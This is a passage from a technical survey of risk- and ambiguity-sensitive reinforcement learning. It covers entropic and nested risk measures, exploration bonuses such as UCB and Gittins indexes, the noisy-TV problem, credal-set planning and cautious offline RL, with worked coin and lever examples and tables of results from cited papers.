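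Xiaosheng Mu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a monotone, law-invariant measure is a weighted average of entropic measures if it obeys the addition rule and values a guaranteed amount at exactly that amount. The curvature of each entropic measure can range from extreme caution (the worst case), through zero (the mean), to extreme optimism (the best case). Doubling all the returns acts like doubling the curvature, so only zero and the two extremes satisfy the scaling rule.

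This still permits blends, such as half the mean plus half the worst case. The same environment rules them out because it implies that the value of a product of independent, non-negative quantities is the product of their values. For two independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, the half-and-half blend values each draw at 0.25, so their product should be worth 0.0625, but applying the blend directly to the product gives 0.125. Only the three pure measures remain, and the two-state example eliminates the mean for static models.

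An agent can still have another attitude despite the theorem. The theorem applies to value functions that depend only on the physical state, and an agent can add other information to the state, such as its belief or the reward it has collected so far. A Bayes-adaptive agent already adds its belief, which is how it can plan correctly with the mean. An agent can also use nested risk measures, which apply ρ again at every step. The theorem doesn't cover these because they are not law-invariant, and their value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. An agent can also search for a good policy directly, for example by gradient descent, although the best policy may have to depend on the history.

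Each of these approaches has a drawback. Even maximising the mean return over two static models is NP-hard in general. If the model is resampled at every step, the agent can solve the mean MDP instead, but that removes the lasting uncertainty that made the problem hard.

### Planning for the original bet

Adding the belief to the state is enough to optimize the mean, but not enough for an ambiguity-averse agent. In the urn example, such an agent updated correctly and still reversed its choice. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) addresses this by adding a different belief to the state. The paper applies the entropic measure across models to each policy's expected cost, which is the smooth criterion with an exponential φ, so its objective is still the original two-stage bet.

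This objective can be treated as the game from the previous section, in which nature incurs a penalty for replacing μ. Under some continuity conditions, the game has an equilibrium consisting of a prior μ* and a policy that is Bayes-optimal for μ*. The planner can solve an ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem for each candidate prior, then search for the prior that is worst once the penalty is taken into account. The same approach works for CVaR, with a limit on how far nature can raise each model's probability.

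In their example, a statistician must decide whether a success probability is 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong decision costs 10. If she believes there is a 10% chance that the success probability is 1/3, and κ is 0.1, she should plan as if that chance were 23.2%. She still decides at once, because an observation is worth its cost only if the chance is between 43% and 57%. When κ is about 0.19 or higher, the pessimistic prior equals the lower of these limits.

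The pessimistic prior μ* depends on the decision problem as well as on what the agent knows. In Bäuerle and Rieder's approach, the agent calculates a plan at the start and can carry it out by updating μ* as observations arrive. If it instead updated its original prior μ and calculated a new pessimistic prior at each step, it could reverse its plan, as in the urn example.

Suppose the agent plays two rounds with the levers from the second section, which give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. It judges each plan by the 50% CVaR across models, which at the start is the lower of the plan's two expected returns. The best plan is to choose the first lever by coin toss, then stay after a success or switch after a failure. Its expected return is 1.18 in both models. This plan is also Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives the two models even odds, which is the pessimistic prior here.

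The levers are a counterexample to Bäuerle and Rieder's further claim that some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the agent chooses its first lever without the coin toss, then stays after a success and switches after a failure, its expected return is only 0.88 when it starts with the worse lever. The best deterministic policy pulls each lever once, and its expected return is 1 in both models. Bäuerle and Rieder wrongly assume that every policy that is best for μ* is also best for the original objective. The agent needs the toss to do better than 1. It must also stick to the result, because if it reconsidered after the toss, it would want to toss again.

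### Nested substitutes

Other methods avoid reversals by changing what the agent values. In 2009, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji extended their smooth criterion to many steps by applying φ at each one. For an agent that receives rewards, with linear utility, the recursion is

V(s, μ) = max over a of φ⁻¹( ∫ φ( E[r + γV(s′, μ′) | s, a, θ] ) dμ(θ) )

where μ′ is the belief after the next observation. Because the agent calculates later values with the preferences it will have at that time, it has no reason to depart from the plan.

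In the urn with two possible compositions, this agent values the red plan at 0.632 and the green plan at 0.564, and bets on red throughout. But the green plan wins with probability 2/3 in both compositions, so it carries no epistemic risk over the whole game, and the original criterion would value it at 0.667. The recursive criterion gives it a lower value because the agent will be unsure about green after the announcement, even though this uncertainty and the uncertainty about black cancel out.

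The recursion is practical. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) gives conditions for dynamic programming with several kinds of recursive preferences, including ambiguity-sensitive ones. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) covers special cases of the 2009 model in which the agent learns. But recursion can restrict the agent's attitude to ambiguity. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), the axioms imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion whatever the agent observes, so adding the same certain amount of utility to every option never changes how the agent ranks them. The exponential φ has this property, but the axioms rule out φ(x) = √x, which would make the agent less averse to ambiguity as its guaranteed return grew.

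Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, use the same structure with a general risk measure. In terms of rewards, a Bayesian risk MDP satisfies

V(s, μ) = max over a of ρ_μ( E[r + V(s′, μ′) | s, a, θ] )

where ρ_μ applies the risk measure to models drawn from the current belief. The horizon is finite, so there is no discounting and the value also depends on the time left. If ρ is the mean, this is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Otherwise the agent applies its penalty to the remaining epistemic risk again at every step.

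*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) studies an infinite-horizon version that keeps the belief fixed during each round of planning. Written out in full, its objective draws a new, independent model at every step, so it combines a nested risk measure with resampled models. The agent updates the belief with new data and then plans again, but its plan doesn't account for that future learning.

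The next table compares these versions for two rounds of the lever problem, with a 50% CVaR and no discounting.

| Policy | Mean return | Original bet | Nested, belief updated | Nested, belief fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left twice | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Pull left, then right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Pull left, switch if it fails | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The original criterion ranks pulling each lever once highest of the three policies. An agent that reconsidered after a successful first pull would abandon that policy, since the left lever would now look better. An agent using the nested criterion with updating avoids this reversal by choosing the third policy from the start, which also has the highest mean return. With a fixed belief, the nested criterion gives all three policies the same value because it ignores both the hedge and the learning.

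Lin and colleagues prove that their nested CVaR is at least as pessimistic as a version that applies CVaR only once. But that version averages later costs under the updated belief instead of following one model to the end, so the result doesn't apply to the original bet. In that bet, pulling left twice is worth 0.47 under the nested criterion but only 0.40 under the original one. A designer who switches to a nested measure therefore can't assume that the agent will be more cautious.

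Consistency is also weak evidence that a nested measure expresses the attitude the designer wanted. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs conditional risk measures under which the rest of that policy is optimal at every stage, whatever has happened so far. A designer with enough freedom to choose the measures can therefore make many different policies consistent.

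A more general approach is to let the agent's preferences depend on its history. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much of that history the agent has to remember. Two histories can share one entry in memory if they end in the same physical state, if each continuation plan has the same value after either history, and if they remain equivalent when the same further step is added to both. This gives the smallest memory that allows the agent's preferences to be evaluated recursively. Under further conditions, including a form of rectangularity, the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes.

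This framework can accommodate, for example, an agent whose caution changes with its past consumption. But dynamic consistency is one of its axioms, so the agent values a recursively built bet. That bet matches the original only if the original preferences were already dynamically consistent. Ellsberg's preferences are not, and a longer memory doesn't make them so. After hearing "not black", Haskell's agent can take account of everything that has happened and everything that can still happen. This excludes the prize for black, which the agent has not won and can no longer win. If the agent now prefers red to green, the axiom therefore rules out an initial preference for the green plan.

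## What follows for exploration?

An agent that tries an unfamiliar action takes on epistemic risk immediately but gets the data that could reduce that risk only afterwards. This gives an ambiguity-averse agent a reason not to explore. An ambiguity-seeking agent has a reason to explore even when it will never use what it learns.

### Two tosses with other attitudes

In the two-toss game from the section on Bayes-adaptive agents, an ambiguity-neutral agent starts with the unknown coin B and switches to the fair coin A after tails. If coin B's bias is p, the expected return of this plan is

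p + p·p + (1 − p)·½ = ½ + ½p + p²

The average over all biases is 13/12, compared with 1 for using coin A twice. But the expected return runs from 0.5 when p = 0 to 2 when p = 1, and its variance across models is about 0.193. Under the quadratic criterion from the third section, with no other risk aversion, the plan is worth

13/12 − (κ/2) × 0.193

This falls below 1 when κ exceeds about 0.86, so a more averse agent uses coin A twice and learns nothing about coin B. Under the exact smooth criterion with an exponential φ, the limit is 0.93.

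Both limits assume that the agent follows a deterministic plan. If it can randomise, and the draw comes after the race, it always explores at least a little. Trying coin B with probability x adds x/12 to the mean, but the variance grows only in proportion to x², so a small enough x is always worthwhile. With κ = 2, for example, the agent would try coin B about 22% of the time.

A maxmin agent doesn't have this option. Suppose it knows only that p lies in some interval. The plan's expected return rises with p and equals 1 at p = 1/2, so the agent is willing to explore only if the lowest p is at least 1/2. Coin B is then at least as good as coin A in every model, so the agent can use it twice, and nothing it could learn would change its choice. An agent that judges plans by their best case starts with coin B whenever the highest p exceeds 1/2, however low the lowest p is.

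A longer game makes information more valuable to a neutral agent, but it helps the averse agents much less. If p is below 1/2, every toss of coin B lowers the expected return, so a maxmin agent that considers such a bias possible never tries coin B, even in a game of a million tosses. With an exponential φ, exploring adds at most (log 2)/κ to the value of the game, because the agent puts half its belief on biases for which no plan beats coin A. With κ = 1, this limit is 0.69 heads. The neutral agent's gain grows without limit, approaching an eighth of a head per toss.

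### Optimism without a taste for ambiguity

Many exploration methods behave like the best-case agent, except that they update the interval as data come in. They are usually studied on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method gives each arm the score

average payoff so far + √(2 log N / n)

where N is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 pulls, one arm has paid off in 60% of 90 pulls and another in 40% of 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.36, so the agent pulls the second arm.

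By the test in the third section, UCB's bonus is ambiguity-seeking, because it leads the agent to give up estimated payoff for an arm it knows less about. But designers use it to keep regret low. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, note that UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, the slowest rate possible. On the last pull, the agent can no longer use new information, so a designer who cared only about payoffs would want to drop the bonus, while someone who enjoyed ambiguity would want to keep it.

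A neutral agent can look optimistic too. An arm's Gittins index is the known payoff per round that a safe arm would have to offer for an agent to be indifferent between the two. Coin B's index in the two-toss game is the 5/9 calculated earlier, which is above the coin's average payoff because information has value. Cohen and Treetanthiploet report that, under suitable assumptions, the Gittins index is a kind of upper confidence bound. Ambiguity aversion lowers the index. Under the quadratic criterion, coin B's index is about 0.49 for an ambiguity-averse agent with κ = 1 and about 0.61 for an ambiguity-seeking agent with κ = −1.

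Cohen and Treetanthiploet wanted to reconcile the optimism of UCB with the pessimism of economic theory, so they built a robust version of the index. At each step, it takes the worst case over an interval of plausible payoff probabilities. The agent explores more when it is more patient and less when the interval is wider. For some settings, the agent is optimistic about arms that look good and pessimistic about arms that look bad.

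In a comparison on 50 arms over 10,000 pulls, UCB was still exploring heavily at the end and had high regret. A moderate amount of robustness gave low average regret that also varied less between simulations, while too much made the agent settle early on a poor arm. So we can't tell from a guarantee about long-run regret how much optimism is useful in a limited time. However, every method started with ten free trials of each arm, which removed much of the ignorance that makes optimism useful.

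### Ambiguity-averse experimenters

Economists have studied the same question to explain why people seem to experiment too little. Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes than ambiguity-neutral ones, but will pay more to learn an arm's true average payoff. The two-toss game shows how both can be true. An agent that learns coin B's bias before playing can choose the better coin for both tosses. The table shows how much this is worth to agents with an exponential φ that follow deterministic plans.

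| κ | Best value without the information | Value with it | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.083 | 1.250 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.203 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.060 | 0.060 |

The agent with κ = 1 refuses to experiment but would pay more than the neutral agent to be told the coin's bias, because knowing it removes the danger of tossing a bad coin. The agent with κ = 10 would pay less than either, because it gives little weight to the models in which coin B is good. Li, in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, finds more generally that the value of information can rise or fall as ambiguity aversion increases.

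Anderson tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment with six two-armed bandits. The participants' indexes were significantly below the optimal ones, yet they were willing to pay significantly more than the optimal amount for information. A simple failure to see that information is useful can't easily explain both results. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001) also tests rival explanations. In an earlier experiment, people experimented too little even though trying an arm had no extra cost and the arms were equally risky once their averages were known. But ambiguity aversion doesn't fit one result well, because the errors changed with the length of the game and not, as the theory predicts, with small changes in the mean and variance of the arms' averages. Anderson concludes that mental shortcuts probably also play a part.

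Li (2019) proves in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* that a maxmin agent has less incentive to experiment with an arm when that arm is more ambiguous, and more incentive when the other arms are more ambiguous. Li also shows that the index of an ambiguous arm can be strictly lower than its index under any single belief in the agent's set. In such cases, a designer can't reproduce the agent's caution by giving an ordinary Bayesian agent the most pessimistic of those beliefs.

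In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021), the ambiguity is instead about noise. The agent can assign a probability to a new project being good, but doesn't know the distribution of the noise in its results. In a two-period example, a safe project pays 1, and the new one pays an average of 2 if it is good or 0 if it is bad. The noise can shift that average by up to 0.5. In the last period, the agent chooses the new project only if the probability that it is good is at least 75%, compared with 50% without the ambiguity.

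In the full model, the confidence the agent needs rises with its ambiguity aversion. If the agent can also get unambiguous information from an expert, it has less need to learn from the project itself, so the required confidence rises further and an ambiguity-averse agent may explore less.

### When noise looks like ignorance

The agents described so far know which part of their uncertainty data can reduce. An agent that confuses the two parts can spend all its time on something it will never learn. In the standard example, the noisy TV, a designer adds a curiosity reward for visiting situations that the agent predicts badly, and the agent finds a television showing random static. Its predictions never improve, so it keeps earning the reward by watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes this as a failure to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

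The same problem arises with the two coins. The first toss of either coin is equally unpredictable, so an agent that seeks out unpredictable outcomes has no reason to prefer coin B. If it then learns that coin B lands heads 90% of the time, it goes back to coin A, which is less predictable, and tosses it forever.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the effect on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The agent could learn the patterns in one half of the grid because they were fixed, while those in the other half changed at random on every visit. The table shows the prediction error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

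| What the agent sought | Error |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Cells it had visited less often | 5.59 |
| A fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

The agent that sought high prediction error soon stopped visiting the learnable half, and its final error was about the same as if it had guessed the pixels. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and subtracts this estimate from the reward. In terms of the law of total variance, this removes the aleatoric part and leaves the epistemic part. The second network's task is easier than the first's because it only has to learn how unpredictable a cell is. On the random cells, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise after 400 steps.

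Hou and colleagues instead reward improvement in the agent's predictions. One of their tests is a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that freezes the car and shows the agent random observations. Adding this control reduced their agent's coverage of the possible positions and speeds from 77% to 67%. Coverage fell from 91% to 61% for an agent that sought disagreement within an ensemble, and from 91% to 13% for one that sought prediction errors in learned features. In principle, disagreement should ignore pure noise, but it often doesn't, for reasons given in the earlier section on ensembles.

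Noise is a harder trap to avoid when the agent controls it, because the agent can produce more at any time. *CIG* (2026) uses such distractors in mazes and puzzles, where the agent decides when the display changes but not what appears. A good score on the main task can also hide the problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), noise reduced the success rate of a novelty-seeking agent by 11%, compared with 8% for an agent that explored by pursuing a goal, but the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room.

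Distributional agents can make a similar mistake if they use the spread of returns as an exploration bonus. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a ten-armed bandit. The best arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and the others' had a standard deviation of 5. An agent that added a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to each arm's average kept choosing the noisier arms, even after it had enough data to identify the best one.

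They proposed multiplying the bonus by c√(log t / t), where t is the number of steps taken. With c = 1, the noisier arms' advantage of 4 shrinks to 0.86 after 100 steps and 0.12 after 10,000. They also measured the spread using only the upper half of the distribution, because optimistic exploration favors actions that might give unusually good returns. Across 49 Atari games, the resulting agent scored on average 483% more than QR-DQN, the agent it was based on. Large gains in a few hard games, such as Venture, can dominate such an average.

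The schedule limits the damage but doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It depends only on time, so the agent still gives the largest bonus to the action with the widest spread of returns. An action first encountered late in training gets almost no bonus, although the agent has no experience of it. Malekzadeh and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring epistemic uncertainty.

### Rewarding epistemic uncertainty alone

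An agent with an explicit belief can calculate the epistemic part directly. In EUBRL, Ma and Lee replace the estimated reward r for each action with

(1 − P) · r + P · E

where E is the epistemic uncertainty about the action, multiplied by a scaling factor η, and P is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows little, P is close to 1 and the agent mostly seeks information. As data come in, P falls and the agent relies more on its reward estimates. Ma and Lee prefer this to adding a bonus, because a bonus leaves the agent relying on a reward estimate that may be badly wrong.

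In the two-toss game, let E be η times the standard deviation of the agent's belief about each coin's bias. Coin A has no epistemic uncertainty, so its guided reward stays at 0.5. With η = 2, coin B's guided reward starts at 0.58, so the agent tries it. After heads, coin B's guided reward is 0.51 and the agent stays with coin B. After tails, it is 0.45 and the agent switches to coin A. This matches the neutral agent's best plan, even though EUBRL plans as if its belief will never change. With η = 1, coin B's guided reward starts at only 0.29, so the agent never tries it. In general, the formula gives an uncertain action an advantage only while E is greater than r, so η determines whether the agent seeks or avoids epistemic uncertainty.

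Ma and Lee prove that, for a suitable η and a broad class of prior beliefs, EUBRL explores almost as efficiently as any algorithm can. In an environment with S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best achievable rate, and it dominates when T is large. They prove a similar result for the number of steps on which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one. Neither guarantee covers a prior that is confidently wrong. In a two-armed counterexample, the agent starts out nearly certain of a false estimate, so E is small, and it is likely to keep choosing the worse arm.

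EUBRL was tested on several small environments that are hard to explore. Chain has five states and random transitions, and its largest reward is at the far end. Loop is deterministic and has two loops, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Mean MDP with a bonus for the belief's variance | 3,465 | – |
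| Mean MDP with a bonus based on visit counts | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean MDP without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

Most of the gain comes from rewarding uncertainty at all. On Chain, the difference between EUBRL and the variance bonus is smaller than the statistical error. EUBRL's advantage is clearer in larger problems. In DeepSea, the agent must cross a grid by accepting the same small penalty at every step, which random exploration almost never does. A version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the random variant of DeepSea in every run, while Thompson sampling did poorly on larger grids. All these environments are small enough for the agent to store an exact belief, and Ma and Lee regard estimating epistemic uncertainty with large neural networks as an open problem.

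### Exploring in training, averse in deployment

A designer may want an agent that seeks epistemic uncertainty while mistakes do little harm and avoids it once they could do serious harm. With the smooth criterion, the designer can in principle make this switch by changing φ, while keeping the agent averse to aleatoric uncertainty throughout. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes both optimism about epistemic uncertainty, to learn faster, and pessimism about aleatoric uncertainty, to make returns less variable. In the quadratic formula, λ also penalises epistemic variance, so an agent with a positive λ gets a bonus for epistemic variance only if κ is below −λ.

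Some distributional agents already change their attitude to risk during training. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a 2022 method that moves from risk-seeking to risk-averse on a schedule. But applying a schedule to the distribution of returns changes the agent's attitude to aleatoric uncertainty. It changes the agent's attitude to epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the predicted distribution includes that uncertainty.

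Exploration in training reduces the penalty an averse agent later applies for epistemic uncertainty. If the agent has never tossed coin B, it chooses coin A for a single toss at any positive κ. If it tossed coin B once in training and saw heads, another toss is worth 2/3 − κ/36 under the quadratic criterion, and the agent chooses coin B unless κ is above 6.

This doesn't help with a coin the agent first meets in deployment. If the agent refuses to try the new coin, it never gets the data that would lower the penalty, so the same aversion makes it refuse again. On average, it loses everything a neutral agent would have gained by exploring, and this loss grows with the length of the game.

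The designer can reduce this loss by separating learning from the agent's ordinary choices. The designer can sell the agent information, for example from a simulator or a human expert, since a moderately averse agent values it more than a neutral one does. The designer can also require a fixed number of trials. Ten compulsory tosses of the new coin would reduce its epistemic variance to a sixth on average, and would lose at most five expected heads compared with coin A, even if the new coin always landed tails. The designer can calculate this limit in advance only because the worst possible result of a toss is known.

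## What follows for caution?

Compulsory trials are not always safe. A car that tries an unfamiliar road can crash, so it may have to choose a route without testing it first. The car may avoid a road because past drives on it were dangerous, or because it has too little data to rule danger out. Aversion to aleatoric risk covers the first case, and aversion to epistemic risk covers the second. An agent with only one of these aversions can fail badly.

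### Two reasons to take the long way round

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a driving task that separates the two. A simulated car must cross a grid to reach a goal. The short route takes 8 steps but passes through three hazard cells, each with a 0.1 probability of causing a crash, so about 27% of drives end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route returns 20.4 on average, and the detour always returns 14.

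The car plans from a fixed record, with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and k observations of each hazard cell, with k from 1 to 50. The simplest agent estimates each cell's crash probability as the share of that cell's observations that were crashes, and maximises the average return. A second agent uses the same estimates but maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of drives. The agent that Löhr and colleagues propose also maximises this CVaR, but replaces the single estimate with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the data have not ruled out.

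In this task, the credal set is an interval of crash probabilities for each cell, and the agent plans for the worst value in each interval. An interval contains every probability that makes the cell's record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. If the record shows no crashes, the upper end is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The credal agent did not crash at any k. The agent that maximised the average return crashed in about 27% of drives, however much data it had. The CVaR agent with single estimates took the detour once it had seen enough crashes, but it drove into the hazard while k was small, because an estimated crash probability of zero gives CVaR no bad outcomes to average. After four observations of each cell, there is a 28% chance that none of the three hazard cells on the short route has a crash on record.

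| What the agent maximises | Four observations per hazard cell, no crashes | Crash probability known to be 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return under the estimate | Short route | Short route |
| CVaR under the estimate | Short route | Detour |
| Average return under the worst case in the intervals | Detour | Short route |
| CVaR under the worst case in the intervals | Detour | Detour |

Löhr and colleagues did not run the standard robust agent in the third row, but its choices follow from the rewards. It takes the detour as long as the crash probability of each hazard cell could be above about 18%. If crashes occur at their true rate, it switches to the short route after roughly 70 observations per cell, accepting a 27% chance of a crash because that route is better on average. The experiment stops at 50 observations, so it would have shown little of this failure.

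On a larger map, the short route crosses a belt of 329 hazard cells, and 13.5% of drives along it end in a crash. The CVaR agent with single estimates drove through the belt with up to 67 observations per cell and was reliably safe only from 167. Each hazard cell has a crash probability of 1.2%, so about 45% of them have no recorded crashes after 67 observations. The planner can probably find a path through these cells, which appear safe only by chance. The credal agent took the detour at every k, which lowered its average return only slightly, from 169.4 to 164. On the small map, the detour lowers the average return by almost a third.

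### When everything looks dangerous

The credal agent also needs good data about the safe detour for its caution to help. With 1,000 clean observations of every ordinary cell, its intervals still allow a 4.6% chance of a crash somewhere on the detour. With 100 observations per cell, that chance would rise to 38%. If the agent also knew little about the hazard cells, the worst 10% of drives would then be crashes on both routes. It would choose the short route, because a crash there comes after fewer steps.

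In other problems, a very cautious agent chooses an action that can't go badly wrong. Löhr and colleagues simulated a hospital that can send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a penalty of 20. The penalty for intensive care is at most 8, which applies when the patient is healthy. The training data included only about six septic patients with unusual symptoms.

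A network that chose the action with the lowest expected cost had an average cost of 1.63 and a CVaR (here, the average of the highest costs) of 10.2. The credal method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the average cost only to 1.97. Löhr and colleagues also applied their cautious decision rule to the network's single estimates and to sets built from an ensemble. Both versions reduced the CVaR, but at roughly three times the average cost, because they sent nearly every patient to intensive care.

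This kind of paralysis doesn't require aversion to epistemic risk, since it also occurred in the version with single estimates, which had no such aversion. The credal method avoided it by comparing each patient with similar patients in the training data, so its sets were wide only where similar patients were rare. With 30 of the unusual septic patients in the training data, the other two versions no longer admitted everyone. The ensemble version then had a CVaR of 6.36, slightly better than the credal method's 6.49.

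### Caution that fades with data

Wang and Zhou calculate how quickly epistemic caution fades as data accumulate. Their agent solves a Bayesian risk MDP, so it applies CVaR across models at every step. For a fixed policy and a large number N of observations, this lowers the value at each state by an average of about

γ · c · σ / √N

before counting the effect on later states. Here σ depends on how much the values of the possible next states vary, and it is larger for states that make up a small share of the data. The factor c depends only on the CVaR level. It is 0.80 for the worst half of models, 1.40 for the worst 20% and 1.75 for the worst 10%. The value of a state also includes the reductions at the states that follow, so the total can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single reduction. Four times as much data halves it.

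An agent that takes the 20% CVaR across models initially values one toss of coin B at 0.1. If half of the tosses it sees land heads, that value rises to about 0.43 after 100 tosses and 0.49 after 10,000. Aversion to chance doesn't fade like this, because the data don't make the next toss more predictable.

Wang and Zhou's result describes an average over possible datasets, and a lucky dataset can still make a cautious agent overconfident. With a lot of data, an agent that uses the worst half of its models still overvalues the toss in about 21% of datasets, and one that uses the worst 10% does so in 4%. A neutral agent overvalues it in about half of datasets.

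How much caution is useful depends on how much harm mistakes do. Wang and Zhou tested this with Frozen Lake, a game on a 4 × 4 grid where the player slips at random and can get stuck in holes. The player doesn't know its chance of getting out of a hole on each attempt. When the chance was 10%, the most cautious of the four CVaR levels they tried, which uses the worst 1% of models, worked best. When the chance was 60% or 80%, the level that uses the worst 20% worked best, because falling in did less harm and taught the player how easy it was to get out.

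The agents that used the worst 10%, 20% or 50% of models all had lower regret than Thompson sampling, but some of this advantage may come from exploring less rather than from caution. To approximate the worst 20%, for example, the algorithm draws five models and uses the lowest of the five values. This minimum varies less than the value from a single sampled model, so the agent explores less.

Strong caution can also become more harmful over time. In a bandit problem with ten arms, the agent that used the worst 10% of models had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. It had avoided large early mistakes by choosing arms already known to be reasonably good, but it was slow to find better ones.

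### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't collect more data before deployment, so epistemic caution can't fade during training. Many offline methods train an ensemble of models and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the simulated rewards. This discourages the agent from actions that the dataset doesn't cover, where the models' errors could make a bad action look good.

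*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses a single risk measure for both kinds of uncertainty. Its algorithm, 1R2R, avoids actions that the data cover poorly and actions whose outcomes depend heavily on chance, because epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both make an action risky under this measure. Earlier methods used separate techniques for staying close to the data and for avoiding risk. 1R2R was competitive on deterministic benchmarks and outperformed existing methods in stochastic environments when the goal was to avoid poor outcomes.

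This pattern makes sense because all the uncertainty about the next state in a deterministic environment is epistemic, so the risk measure acts much like a penalty on disagreement. The measure also covers aleatoric uncertainty, but this matters only when the environment is stochastic. The drawback is that the designer can't reduce one kind of caution without reducing the other. *One Risk to Rule Them All* suggests composite risk measures, like the nested ones in the section on ensembles, for adjusting the two separately.

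Ni and colleagues argue that offline agents often don't need explicit caution. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models and maximises the average return across them. It uses the same model for a whole simulated run, as in a two-stage bet where the model is drawn once and then stays fixed. The agent's actions also depend on what has happened so far in the episode, so it can adapt after deployment, as their bandit agent did when it tried the unseen arm.

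NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The best cautious method had a higher average score on each group of tasks. The gap was smallest on one set of running and hopping tasks, where NEUBAY scored 80.1 against 83.6, and largest on mazes, where it scored 28.8 against 64.9. NEUBAY did best when the data left room for improvement. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

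Ni and colleagues also added a penalty on ensemble disagreement to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores, excluding the manipulation and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Manipulation | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
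| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On one hopping dataset, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties made the results much worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. The comparison also favours NEUBAY somewhat, because Ni and colleagues had chosen its other settings to work well without a penalty.

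Removing the penalty also made the agent overestimate its future returns. An agent that simulates only a few steps has to estimate the return from all later steps, and this estimate tends to be too high. NEUBAY therefore simulates much longer, often 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. With the strictest stopping rule Ni and colleagues tried, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5. So a penalty may help an offline agent partly by correcting this overestimation, as in the actor-critic methods described earlier.

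These scores are a poor test of whether an agent is cautious enough, because they measure average returns in simulation, where a robot that falls over loses points but doesn't break anything. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality data or moderate coverage in settings where the agent can adapt after deployment, and suggest bringing back the penalties where safety is critical. For an offline agent that must also avoid known risks, 1R2R seems a better starting point, because NEUBAY is neutral towards aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty.

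### Caution learned from experience

In all these methods, the designer chooses how cautious the agent should be. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues instead let agents learn how cautious to be. They first distinguish the attitudes using choices between two boxes of marbles. The agent picks a box and receives the payoff of one marble drawn from it at random. Red marbles are worth −1, white ones 0 and green ones 1, while blue marbles have an unknown payoff.

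In case A, the agent knows the contents of both boxes, and the right one has the higher average payoff. In the other cases, the left box always pays 0. The right box holds equal numbers of red and green marbles in case B and ten blue marbles in case C. Case D is like case C, except that the agent knows the payoffs of four of the marbles.

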